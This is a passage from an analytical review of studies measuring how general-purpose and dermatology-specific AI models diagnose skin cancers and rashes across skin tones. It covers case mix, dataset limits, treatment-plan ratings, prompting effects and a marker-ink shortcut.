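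MILK10k shows a difference by skin tone, but in the opposite direction to DDI. In Frederickson and colleagues' table, GPT-5.2 got 61 of 92 lesions right in group 2 and 38 of 92 in group 4. An ordinary test of two proportions gives p = 0.0007 for that difference, which would remain significant after correction for all ten possible pairs of groups. This is hard to reconcile with their report of no statistically significant difference between any two groups on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

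Adding the ordinary close-up photograph raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy on this task from 56% to about 61%. The paper reports no sign that the photograph helped any one group more than the others.

### The mix of cancers

DDI's skin groups differ most obviously in which cancers they contain. Rare kinds make up two thirds of the cancers on skin types V and VI, but about one in eight on lighter skin. Scores on cancers follow the same pattern, with similar results for types I–II and III–IV and far lower ones for types V–VI.

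The scoring made this worse. Bhagwat and colleagues accepted any diagnosis in the same family for melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the cancers that count as common in DDI. For the rare cancers, which had no such family, a model mostly had to name the disease itself, such as mycosis fungoides or Kaposi sarcoma.

The published averages show how much of the fall in scores the mix of common and rare cancers could explain. This calculation assumes that skin colour makes no difference and that each model has one average score for common cancers and another for rare ones. For ChatGPT, scores of 1.55 for common cancers and 0.26 for rare ones reproduce its results on the lightest and darkest groups. No pair of scores exactly reproduces Gemini's results on both groups. Of the pairs that match its result on the lightest group, 2.45 for common cancers and zero for rare ones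 comes closest to its result on the darkest.

| Average score on cancers | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2, actual | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, if only the mix mattered | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, actual | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, if only the mix mattered | 2.10 | 2.15 | 0.82 |

The mix of cancers could therefore explain ChatGPT's whole fall and almost nine tenths of Gemini's, and chance could account for the remainder. This explanation is consistent with the figures but not established by them. If Gemini averaged 0.5 on rare cancers, the mix would explain only about two thirds of its fall, and a substantial part could be due to skin colour or something else. The calculation also assumes that all common cancers are equally easy, which is not true.

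Housley, Samia and Motaparthi note in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (2025) that DDI has no basal cell carcinomas on type V or VI skin, so the common cancers on those skin types must all be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. In Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra was much better at recognising basal cell carcinomas than melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. If ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar strengths, even a comparison limited to DDI's common cancers would favour light skin.

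The results on harmless lesions support the same explanation. Their diagnoses are much better matched across skin groups, and neither model did significantly worse on the darkest group than on the lightest. If dark skin made pictures harder to read in general, the scores on harmless lesions should have fallen too. Pigment could still hide the signs of cancer in particular.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) studies image models rather than chatbots. It tries to separate the effects of disease and skin tone by using the features these models extract from a picture, without retraining them. It finds a small skin tone effect on DDI.

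Frederickson and colleagues do not report which cancers each MILK10k tone group contains. GPT-5.2 had the right diagnosis in its top three for 36 of the 38 cancers in the darkest group, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 did so for at most 19 of the 48 cancers on types V and VI in DDI. The darkest MILK10k group is unlikely to contain many skin lymphomas, since the model could name nearly every cancer in it. The diagnostic scheme may also have helped the model. According to ISIC, MILK10k sorts lesions into 11 broad categories, one of which groups all the less common cancers, although the dataset also includes more specific diagnoses.

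### Naming a cancer and calling it malignant

The average scores from Bhagwat and colleagues measure only how well the models named the lesions, and their figures for cancer warnings combine all skin types. The gap between skin tones could be much smaller for warnings than for naming.

Two smaller studies tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on parts of DDI. In one, Housley and colleagues used 324 photographs of six kinds of lesion. GPT-4o gave melanoma as its top diagnosis for 100% of the melanomas on skin types I and II, 29% on types III and IV, and 43% on types V and VI. They concluded that the model is significantly less sensitive to melanoma on darker skin.

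Those percentages are based on very few melanomas. The published confidence intervals match scores of 5 of 5 in the lightest group, 2 of 7 in the middle group and 3 of 7 in the darkest. Housley and colleagues reported p = 0.038 for the difference between the lightest and darkest groups, using a test designed for larger samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives 0.08. They also reported a clearer gap (p = 0.007) when any of the model's three diagnoses could count as correct. That is odd because two extra guesses cannot lower the darkest group's score or raise the lightest group's 5 of 5, so the gap cannot widen.

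GPT-4o also misdiagnosed other lesions as melanoma. Its accuracy at telling melanoma from other lesions was 71% on skin types I and II and 42% on types V and VI. Because so few of the lesions were melanomas, an accuracy of 42% means that it diagnosed melanoma in more than half of the other lesions on dark skin. Part of this difference may again come from the mix of lesions, because basal cell carcinomas, which are often pink or pearly rather than brown, appear only in the lighter groups.

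Housley and colleagues found no significant difference between skin types in whether GPT-4o called lesions benign or malignant. Shah and Agarwal (2026) got a similar result in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, using 102 photographs, 34 from each skin group, with half of them showing cancers.

| GPT-4o on 102 DDI photographs | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
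|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 10 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Cancers called malignant | 9 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Harmless lesions called benign | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 |

GPT-4o named fewer lesions correctly on the darkest skin than on the lightest, but it called the same number of cancers malignant in both groups. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, since chance could move a sensitivity based on 17 cancers by more than 20 points. Shah and Agarwal also report that GPT-4o mistook a photograph of Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer, on type V or VI skin for "post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation", the harmless dark mark that a healed rash leaves behind. Three skin-diagnosis apps missed the cancer too.

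The difference in task alone can't explain why the two 2026 studies disagree, because Frederickson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on both tasks and found no decline on either. But it does affect how worrying the DDI result is, because a model that mistakes a skin lymphoma for a squamous cell carcinoma still gives the patient a reason to see a doctor.

### Photographs and dermoscopic images

DDI contains smartphone photographs and no dermoscopic images, although Housley and colleagues call its images dermatoscopic. The MILK10k images given to GPT-5.2 were mostly taken through a dermoscope, which reduces glare and fills much of the frame with the lesion, leaving less surrounding skin in the picture. It can also reveal structures that are hard to see in a phone photograph. This might help more on dark skin, where lesions often contrast less with the surrounding skin.

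Frederickson and colleagues can't confirm or rule this out because they tested the dermoscopic image alone and both images together, but never the close-up alone. If close-ups of dark skin were misleading, adding them should have worsened results for the darkest group, and the paper reports no such effect. But a model given both images can rely on the dermoscopic one. MILK10k has a close-up of every lesion, so testing close-ups alone would require no new images.

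### How dark the darkest group is

The term "dark skin" also has a different meaning in each dataset. DDI uses Fitzpatrick types, while MILK10k uses a six-step scale that ISIC deliberately kept distinct from them. Most MILK10k patients have skin in the middle of that scale. MILK10k's lesions come from clinics in Austria, Turkey, Australia, New York and North Macedonia.

Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, trained a neural network to estimate skin type from dermoscopic images. They fine-tuned it on pictures of 64 people whose skin types experts had assigned in person. When they ran it on MILK10k, it classified the skin as type V or VI for about 31 of 5,240 lesions (0.6%). The two darkest classes on MILK10k's own skin tone scale contain 111 lesions. If the estimate is right, fewer than a third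 of those are on type V or VI skin.

The network tends to rate dark skin as lighter than it is. Among people whose skin type was known, its estimates were about half a step too light for type V and almost a full step too light for type VI. MILK10k therefore probably includes more than 31 lesions on dark skin.

A second network from Benčević and colleagues estimates the individual typology angle, the colour measure on which lower values mean darker skin, and agrees much better with colorimeter readings. It placed almost no MILK10k images below about −25°, whereas the colorimeter readings from the 64 people went down to about −50°. Its estimate for a single image can be off by more than 20°, but it has little overall bias, so this is fairly good evidence that MILK10k has very few images of the darkest skin.

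This could explain most of the apparent contradiction. In DDI, neither model did worse on cancers in types III and IV than in types I and II, and scores fell only in types V and VI. If the darkest MILK10k group is mostly people with type III or IV skin, Frederickson and colleagues found no decline over a range where Bhagwat and colleagues also found none. The GPT-5.2 result would then be little evidence of how the model performs on types V and VI.

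Scores fell in DDI's darkest group, but the group averages can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of case mix. Common cancers make up about the same share of cases in types I and II as in types III and IV, and the case mix changes only in the darkest group.

Frederickson and colleagues write that MILK10k also includes Fitzpatrick types, although ISIC's description mentions only the six-step scale. They have published the identifiers of their 460 lesions, so if the Fitzpatrick types exist, anyone could check the labels by sorting the same lesions by type.

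### Chance and model version

Small samples are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Gemini's fall on DDI is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and ChatGPT's remained significant after correction (p = 0.027). MILK10k's darkest group has only 38 cancers, but GPT-5.2 included 36 of them in its top three diagnoses, which implies a true rate above 80% even allowing for chance. A fall as large as Gemini's on DDI would have been obvious in this group, though a fall of five or ten points could have gone unnoticed.

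The model is also an unlikely explanation. Bhagwat and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 in a browser through a university account, while Frederickson and colleagues accessed GPT-5.2 directly. The browser version may compress photographs, add hidden instructions or send a request to a different variant of the model. These differences could change the overall score, but there is no obvious reason they would lower it only for cancers on dark skin. Gemini, which is made by a different company, showed the same pattern on the same photographs, which suggests that the cause is the photographs or the diseases they show.

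GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to be the newest general-purpose models with published results on biopsied lesions split by skin tone. Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 lesions from MILK10k, but that is too few to compare skin tones well, because a typical sample of that size would include only about four lesions from the two darkest skin-tone classes.

### A matched comparison

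Some of the work needs no new patients. *Supplementary Materials for “Fitzpatrick skin type prompting does not improve diagnostic accuracy”* (Bhagwat et al., 2026) contains the models' replies and scores. A researcher could combine these with DDI's diagnoses and count the cancer warnings for each skin type, separately for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma. This could show whether a 40-point gap remains, but 16 cases of common cancers on types V and VI are too few to detect a 10-point gap.

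A new comparison would have to match each cancer on dark skin with the same type of cancer on light skin, at a similar size and stage and on the same part of the body. Researchers should photograph every lesion with the same kind of camera and also take a dermoscopic image, so that they can test each type of image alone. They should measure skin colour with a single colorimeter, since readings from two devices can differ by more than neighbouring skin-tone groups do. They should also run each model on each image several times, so that ordinary variation in its answers isn't mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

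Collecting enough cancers is the hardest part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% in one skin group to 60% in another, a study needs about 80 cancers in each group. To detect a drop from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 in each. DDI has 48 cancers on type V and VI skin, and MILK10k's darkest group has 38, many of them probably on skin lighter than type V. Several hospitals would have to pool their records to reach the required numbers, preferably including some in countries where most patients have dark skin.

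Matching tests whether a model reads the same cancer less well on dark skin, but not whether patients with dark skin get worse answers overall. They could get worse answers even if skin colour had no effect on the model, because their cancers are more often of a type or in a place that it handles badly, such as melanoma on the sole of the foot. Measuring the overall difference requires an unmatched sample with a realistic mix of diseases. DDI lacks that mix, because most of its cancers on dark skin are rare types rather than the squamous and basal cell carcinomas that Goon and colleagues describe as most common. The fall from 2.10 to 0.65 therefore probably exaggerates the disadvantage for a typical patient with dark skin and cancer.

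## Rashes and treatment advice compared across skin tones

Most of the people who sent photographs to SCIN had a rash or an infection, and very few had cancer. But most tests that compare results across skin tones use biopsied growths. Dolphin and Knowles tested three models mostly on rashes but did not split the results by skin tone. The tests that compare results on rashes across skin tones are small, or cover older models or models built for dermatology.

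### The same condition on light and dark skin

An early test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 25 pairs of photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Each pair showed the same condition on lighter skin (type I or II) and darker skin (type IV, V or VI). GPT-4's final diagnosis was right for 11 of the 25 photographs of lighter skin (44%) and 3 of the 25 of darker skin (12%).

Pairing gives both groups the same conditions in the same numbers, so if GPT-4 can't recognise a rare disease, it loses a point in each group and the gap stays the same. In DDI, by contrast, rare cancers are concentrated in the darkest group. But pairing by condition doesn't equalise severity, body part or picture quality. McGrath and colleagues also matched their pictures on severity and location, and ChatGPT-4 Vision's gap was smaller, at 57% against 43%. Many disease labels in Fitzpatrick17k are wrong, so some of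 the 25 pairs may not show the same condition.

The 32-point gap is probably not due to chance alone, but its true size could be anywhere from about 9 to 55 points. A paired test counts only the pairs in which GPT-4 got one photograph right and the other wrong, and the published totals don't show how many there were. If GPT-4 was right on both photographs in three pairs, then it was right on only the light-skin photograph in eight pairs and on only the dark-skin photograph in none (p = 0.008). If it was never right on both, those counts are 11 and 3 (p = 0.057).

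With 25 photographs in each group, a test like this would usually miss a gap of less than about 35 points. Detecting a fall from 44% to 34% would take about 370 photographs in each group. There are also too few pairs to show which conditions cause the gap. The researchers estimated that accuracy fell by 7.1 points with each step up the Fitzpatrick scale. That estimate mostly reflects the difference between the two groups, because the sample had no type III skin and only two photographs of type IV.

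### Scores for each Fitzpatrick type

Two papers about new dermatology models give larger samples or finer divisions. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 3,333 Fitzpatrick17k photographs of the collection's ten most common diseases. *Skin-R1* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used another subset of Fitzpatrick17k. SkinGPT-R1 and Skin-R1 answer in text, as a chatbot does, but their developers trained them on skin disease. MedGemma 1.5 is a medical model from Google, and GPT-4o mini is the only general-purpose model in the table.

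| Model | Built for | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | General use | – | – | – | – | 30.6% | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Medicine | – | – | – | – | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| SkinGPT-R1 | Dermatology | 41.4% | – | – | – | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| Skin-R1 | Dermatology | 52.5% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |

The dashes mark results that Shen and colleagues show only in charts. They describe a decline on darker skin for the models they compared with their own, and MedGemma did worst on type VI. The printed numbers show that GPT-4o mini was wrong about 70% of the time on dark skin, but not how much better it did on light skin. Its drop from type V to type VI could easily be due to chance, because the two types together have only a few hundred photographs if dark skin is about as common in this subset as in the whole collection.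 The ten diseases may also be unevenly spread across skin types, and the photographs were not paired by disease.

SkinGPT-R1 scored lowest on type I skin, the reverse of the usual pattern. Shen and colleagues credit a design that takes skin tone into account, but overlap between training and test pictures could also explain the result. The training data included 8,220 samples from the Fitzpatrick Black Skin Disease Dataset. If that dataset shares photographs with Fitzpatrick17k, as its name suggests it might, the model was trained on some of the test pictures of dark skin. On DDI, its accuracy was 7.1% in its worst skin-tone group.

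Skin-R1 scored lowest on type II, so its scores don't fall steadily as skin gets darker. The simple average is 52% for types I to IV and 49% for types V and VI. Liu and colleagues call these drops slight. They give no scores by skin type for any general-purpose model. Their other diagnosis tests were multiple choice, which is easier than naming a disease unprompted, so Skin-R1's scores may not be comparable with SkinGPT-R1's.

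### Claude Sonnet 4 and Dermflow

The most informative test of rashes by skin tone also covers treatment. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* (Mijares, Bisch and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4, as it stood in July 2025, with Dermflow, a commercial dermatology system from Prava Medical that questions the patient before suggesting a diagnosis.

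The study used 60 photographs of ten rashes and infections from SCIN, and 27 photographs of nine kinds of growth from DDI. Each condition appears equally often in each of the three skin tone groups. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list.

| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, right diagnosis listed | 7 of 29 | 6 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
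| Dermflow, right diagnosis listed | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, quality of plan (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.97 | 3.44 |
| Dermflow, quality of plan (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.99 | 3.47 |

Overall, Dermflow listed the right diagnosis for 86% of the photographs and Claude for 24%, but the comparison is unfair because Dermflow also had a patient history and Claude had only the photograph. The histories were also ideal, since clinicians wrote one for each diagnosis in medical language and Dermflow received the answer to any question it asked. Mijares and colleagues' 2025 test on pigmented lesions had the same imbalance.

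Mijares and colleagues expect the objection that they have shown only that history helps. They reply that the real question was whether a system could gather the right history by itself. That is reasonable, but the study needed a third arm in which Claude received the same history before making a diagnosis. Instead, they argue that the history must explain the diagnostic gap because the two systems wrote equally good treatment plans once they had the same information. This is weak evidence, because planning treatment for a known disease is a different task from diagnosing it.

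The prompt may also have lowered Claude's score. According to the paper, the prompt allowed the models to list up to four diagnoses with a likelihood above 85%, plus one or two dangerous ones. At most one of several competing diagnoses can be that likely, so a model that followed the instruction literally would list very few. Claude was right on 13 of the 60 SCIN photographs (22%). In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had the right diagnosis in its top three for 49% of SCIN cases, though the cases and scoring differed.

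The researchers also appear to have a stake in Dermflow. They restrict access to their data to protect parts of the system during "technology transfer and commercialization processes", and they list improving the system as a development priority. This is a reason to want an independent repeat, especially of the 86%, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Neither system was significantly less accurate on dark skin, but with 29 photographs in each group, chance could hide a gap of about 20 points. Claude's score was also so low that it had little room to fall. Dermflow's steady accuracy is even harder to interpret because patients with the same disease had the same history whatever their skin colour, so Dermflow could have done equally well in all three groups by relying on the text. Mijares and colleagues suggest that gathering a history makes diagnosis fairer, but their data can't show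 this because Claude had no measurable gap without a history.

### Lower-rated plans for the same disease

Mijares and colleagues had both systems write treatment plans from the correct diagnosis and the history that Dermflow had collected. Two dermatologists rated each plan on eight criteria, including safety, treatment, patient advice and follow-up, without knowing which system had written it. The average rating was lower for the darkest skin tone group than for the lightest, by 0.73 for Dermflow and 0.91 for Claude. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001).

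Rashes and infections account for most of the fall in plan ratings. Ratings for growths showed no significant decline, although there were only nine growths in each skin group. If the ratings for growths did not fall at all, those for rashes and infections must have dropped by about 1.1 points for Dermflow and 1.3 for Claude on the five-point scale, roughly the difference between a good plan and a mediocre one.

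The diseases were the same in every group, so differences in disease can't be the cause. Mijares and colleagues suggest that the models learned from too few good examples of how to treat rashes on dark skin. They also suggest that the reviewers may have judged plans for dark-skinned patients more strictly because they knew how poorly medicine has served these patients. They report hiding the system's name from the reviewers, but not the patient's skin type. Stricter judging should have lowered the ratings for growths too, which counts somewhat against this explanation. On the other hand, the ratings fell on all eight points. If the plans had only left out a few facts about treating dark skin, the ratings for treatment and advice should have fallen much more than the others.

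Dermflow's questions might also have contributed to the decline. The system chose them after receiving the photograph, and both systems planned treatment from the answers. If it asked less useful questions when the photograph showed a rash on dark skin, both sets of plans would have suffered, which would explain why the two systems declined by similar amounts. Comparing the collected histories across skin groups would test this explanation.

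The SCIN diagnoses could also be less reliable on dark skin. They are dermatologists' opinions, and the researchers deliberately chose half of the rash photographs from cases where the dermatologists agreed only moderately. A reviewer who could see the picture would rate a plan for the wrong disease poorly. DDI's diagnoses come from biopsies, and the plans for its growths did not clearly get worse on dark skin.

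Random variation between replies probably matters less. When Boostani and colleagues repeated their psoriasis questions on a small set of photographs, the dermatologists gave the treatment advice the same rating 90 to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

### Redness, dark marks and light treatment

A correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment if the model misjudges how severe the disease is. In the psoriasis test, the dermatologists graded severity from redness, thickness and scale. Suppose a doctor scores each from 0 to 4 and takes the average. A plaque that scores 3 on all three averages 3, but if pigment hides most of the redness and the doctor gives it a 1, the average falls to 2.3. The patient may then get a cream when they need something stronger.

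ChatGPT-5's severity grades usually matched the dermatologists' in that test, but none of the patients had dark skin. Repeating the test on skin types V and VI would not be enough if the dermatologists graded from photographs, because they might overlook the same redness as the model. The model would then score well while underrating the disease. Grades from in-person examinations would be a better reference, because the doctor can feel how thick the plaque is.

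Dark marks are another reason the same plan can be good for one patient and poor for another. Inflamed skin often leaves a dark patch after it heals, and on darker skin the patch tends to be more obvious and last longer, sometimes for months. An eczema plan that would be complete for a pale patient may therefore be incomplete for a dark-skinned patient if it doesn't warn about the marks and advise treating flare-ups early and avoiding products that irritate the skin. Without that warning, a patient might mistake the leftover mark for active disease and keep applying a steroid cream.

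Mijares and colleagues give another example, phototherapy, which treats psoriasis and eczema with ultraviolet light. Both the response and the risk of darkening depend on how much pigment the skin has. Fitzpatrick devised his scale to choose doses for this kind of treatment, so a plan that recommends a standard course without establishing the patient's skin type lacks information needed to set the dose.

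Safety advice can fail in the same way. "Come back if the redness spreads" is a common warning for a skin infection, but it is little use to someone whose skin barely shows redness. Warmth, swelling and pain are better signs to mention. These examples could plausibly explain the lower ratings, but the published scores don't show which omissions lowered them.

### Dermatologists' ratings of SkinGPT-4

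In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology*, Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025) also assessed more than diagnosis. They had dermatologists rate SkinGPT-4's replies to 300 SCIN cases, including eczema, psoriasis, ringworm and hives. SkinGPT-4 is a specialised model trained on more than 50,000 images of skin disease.

The gap between the lightest and darkest skin was 0.10 for accuracy, 0.10 for how informative the reply was, 0.11 for usefulness to a doctor and 0.15 for usefulness to a patient. By the paper's definition, the accuracy gap is a difference of 10 percentage points in correct diagnoses. Usefulness to patients, which had the largest gap, depends on more than accuracy, since a reply can name the right disease and still be unclear or irrelevant to the person reading it. But if the cases were spread evenly over the six skin types, there were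 50 at each end of the scale, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to 20 points.

SkinGPT-4 also described things that were not in the picture, and about 18% of its replies contained errors about anatomy or objects. In one case it gave the right diagnosis but described a large pink bruise on a knee from a fall, which did not match the photograph. Nijjer and colleagues do not report whether such errors were more common on dark skin.

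The paper contradicts itself, referring to one dermatologist in some places and three in others, and giving the model's average difference between skin types as 0.10 in one passage and 0.531 in another. SkinGPT-4 was also the weakest of the five models on the Yale hospital records. These ratings are therefore poor evidence about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### Other countries and children

Scores on American collections such as SCIN and DDI may not hold in places with different skin diseases, phones and patients. *DermAI* (Borba and Ren, 2026) describes an app that doctors in Brazil use to photograph skin lesions during ordinary consultations, with various phones and across a range of skin tones. In preliminary experiments, specialised models trained on public collections performed poorly on the Brazilian photographs and improved after further training on local ones. General-purpose models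 learn from much broader data, so they might perform better, but scores on American collections can't show whether they do.

Children are missing from much of this evidence too. Ward and colleagues removed photographs from SCIN that might show children, so the Dermflow test covers only adults with eczema and impetigo, though both are common in childhood. The youngest patient in the psoriasis test was 19. PASSION, the collection of childhood skin conditions from sub-Saharan Africa, would suit a test of general-purpose models. Few of the collections that researchers usually use are like it, and a test on it would still need photographs of lighter-skinned children with the same diseases for comparison.

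## Experiments that change the prompt, the examples or the training

Comparing groups of patients can reveal a gap in performance but rarely its cause, because the groups differ in more than skin colour. An experiment can keep the photographs the same and change one thing about how the model handles them. Two such changes had small or mixed effects. Bhagwat and colleagues stated the patient's skin type, while Dolphin and Knowles added other patient details, which improved Claude's performance and worsened Gemini's. Worked examples and retraining have had larger effects, though not always the intended ones.

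### Worked examples in the prompt

A developer building a skin app on a general-purpose model might put a dozen worked examples (photographs with the right answer attached) before each question, which is much cheaper than retraining the model. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested how such examples affect GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. The study used the DDI photographs of skin types I–II and V–VI. It kept 104 for testing, half from each group, and drew the examples from the other 311. About a quarter of the lesions in each group were cancers.

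Without examples, GPT-4o did about equally well on light and dark skin. With examples, its F1 score rose on dark skin (types V–VI) and fell on light skin (types I–II). Cancers were as common among the examples as in the test set, so a difference in cancer rates can't explain the change. The same thing happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or an equal mix, which suggests that the gain on dark skin didn't come from learning what cancer looks like there.

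The test lesions stayed the same, so case mix alone can't have caused the change, but it may have affected which group benefited. Most of DDI's cancers on dark skin are rare types. If the examples made GPT-4o more likely to call any odd-looking lesion malignant, results for the dark-skinned group would improve even if skin colour had no effect.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because a model can raise its F1 score just by flagging more lesions. F1 equals twice the number of cancers flagged, divided by the number of lesions flagged plus the number of cancers. In a group of 52 lesions, 13 of them cancers, a model that flags four lesions and is right about two scores 0.24. A model that flags all 52 scores 0.40, although it can't tell cancers from harmless lesions. With equal numbers of examples from each skin group and equal cancer rates, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about 10 percentage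 points more often on dark skin than on light. Some of the change in F1 may therefore come from calling more lesions on dark skin malignant, and some may be due to chance, since each group had only about 13 cancers.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, called lesions malignant about 20 percentage points more often on dark skin than on light skin even without examples. Balanced examples reduced that difference slightly.

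In another experiment, Xu and colleagues made cancers more common among the examples of one skin group than the other. The models copied the imbalance, and the gap between the two groups in how often they answered "malignant" reached 30 points. When the researchers did the same with chest X-rays of men and women, the gap was closer to 10 points. They suggest that a model has to recognise a group before it can treat it differently, and these models identified skin type much more accurately than sex from an X-ray. Telling very light skin from very dark skin is much easier than sorting people into six skin tones, which the five open models that Lu tested did poorly.

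This matters mainly to developers, since patients don't put worked examples in their questions. A developer who took examples from a clinic where nearly all the cancers were on light skin could accidentally teach the model that lesions on dark skin are usually harmless. Xu and colleagues advise matching the share of cancers to the patients the model will see, both overall and within each skin group, though their GPT-4o result shows this may not be enough.

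### Marker dots and the answer "malignant"

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's internal calculations, so some of the same researchers looked for an open model that behaved similarly. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found one in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model that also improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin when it had worked examples. They then searched for the visual features that pushed it towards "malignant":

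1. **Label the photographs.** A separate model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each photograph matches each of thousands of words. The list combines 20,000 common English words with dermatology terms, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance what matters.
2. **Find each concept's direction.** OpenFlamingo represents each photograph and prompt as a long list of numbers, *a*, from which it produces the answer. A linear regression finds the combination of those numbers that best predicts the OpenCLIP scores for a word such as "tattoo". Scaled to a length of one, that combination is the concept's direction, *v*.
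3. **Measure its pull.** The researchers calculate how much the log-probability of the answer "malignant", *S*, would change if *a* moved slightly in that direction, and average the result over all *N* photographs:

pull = (1/N) × Σ ∇S(a) · v

4. **Check it against chance.** They repeat the procedure on resampled sets of photographs and keep only concepts whose pull differs reliably from zero, after correcting for the number of concepts tested.

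A positive pull means that more of the concept makes "malignant" more likely. Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simple drawings, controlling which features predicted the label during training and then reversing one feature's link to the label in the test drawings. The method still correctly identified the direction of that feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates features with answers. It failed on features defined by position, such as left and right.

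On the DDI photographs, the concepts "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) or both shifted predictions towards "malignant" in three of the four combinations of skin group and prompt, all except light skin with worked examples. But most of the photographs that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy.

To test whether the ink itself mattered, the researchers had Gemini 3 generate pictures of plain skin with no lesion, then added four purple dots to each. The dots made "malignant" more likely on skin types V–VI whether or not the prompt contained examples, but on types I–II only when it contained none. Because the pictures were otherwise the same, the dots must have caused the rise. Contrast doesn't explain why the effect remained on dark skin when the prompt contained examples, since the dots were the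 same dark purple in both groups and would have stood out more on light skin.

Ink on the skin reflects a doctor's suspicion, not a feature of the lesion. If marked lesions are more often cancer in a model's training pictures, the model can take a shortcut and score well by detecting the ink. That doesn't help a patient at home whose melanoma is unmarked, and someone who circles a harmless mole before photographing it might get a false alarm.

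Janizek and colleagues suggest that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink on light and dark skin. This fits DDI, where rulers and pen marks are rarer in the photographs of dark skin. The model could have learned to ignore ink on light skin from examples of marked but harmless lesions, but had too few such examples on dark skin to learn the same there. The researchers did not test this explanation, or erase the ink from the real photographs to see whether the difference in accuracy disappeared. The experiment with the dots therefore shows that the model uses a shortcut, but not how much of the gap the shortcut causes.

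With the same method, the researchers also found that a slightly larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave "malignant" a lower probability when they placed a patch of skin on a face, neck or scalp than when they showed it on a plain skin background. This tendency would be dangerous in a model that people used, because skin cancer is common on the face. The researchers tested for it only on light skin.

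The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it can't show whether GPT-4o uses ink in the same way, even if the two models behave alike. But the dot test doesn't need that access, so anyone could run it on GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 by comparing answers to the same photograph with and without dots.

### Darker moles and darker skin

Cirone, Akrout and colleagues had already tried altering photographs in 2024. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested GPT-4V (OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images) and the open model LLaVA on 20 prompts with three images each. GPT-4V was right 85% of the time and LLaVA 45%.

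When the researchers darkened a harmless mole without changing its other features, both GPT-4V and LLaVA classified it as melanoma. When they lightened a melanoma, GPT-4V still recognised it but LLaVA did not. LLaVA also mistook red lines drawn around a mole for sunburn, while GPT-4V recognised them as annotations. GPT-4V identified melanoma on skin of colour, but LLaVA gave an uncertain answer.

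Cirone and colleagues showed that such errors happen, but they tested too few images to estimate how often. The result for the darkened mole suggests that both models treated dark pigment in itself as a warning sign. If harmless moles tend to be darker on dark skin, this would cause more false alarms there. However, the researchers changed the colour of the mole but not the surrounding skin, so they did not directly test the effect of skin colour.

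A direct test would show a model the same lesion on lighter and darker skin. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) describes software that could make such pairs. It learns how colour varies from unlabelled photographs and can re-render a skin condition in different colours. Factors such as blood flow and the camera's white balance can be adjusted separately. The researchers propose using the software for teaching and for creating more varied training data.

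Such pairs would remove the differences in disease, body part and camera that complicate every comparison on DDI. But the software would have to show the disease as it looks on the new skin colour. Merely darkening a picture of a red rash could produce a rash that no patient has. Dermatologists would need to check the edited pictures against real ones before anyone could treat a drop in accuracy as an effect of skin colour.

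### Retraining on more varied skin

A performance gap between skin-tone groups can narrow because the model improves on the lower-scoring group or because it gets worse on the higher-scoring one. *DermoGPT* (2026), which introduces another dermatology model, measures fairness as the accuracy of the worst group divided by that of the best. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on light skin and 40% on dark skin, a ratio of 0.67. If its accuracy on light skin fell to 42%, the ratio would rise to 0.95 even though its accuracy on dark skin had not changed. The paper therefore also reports each group's accuracy.

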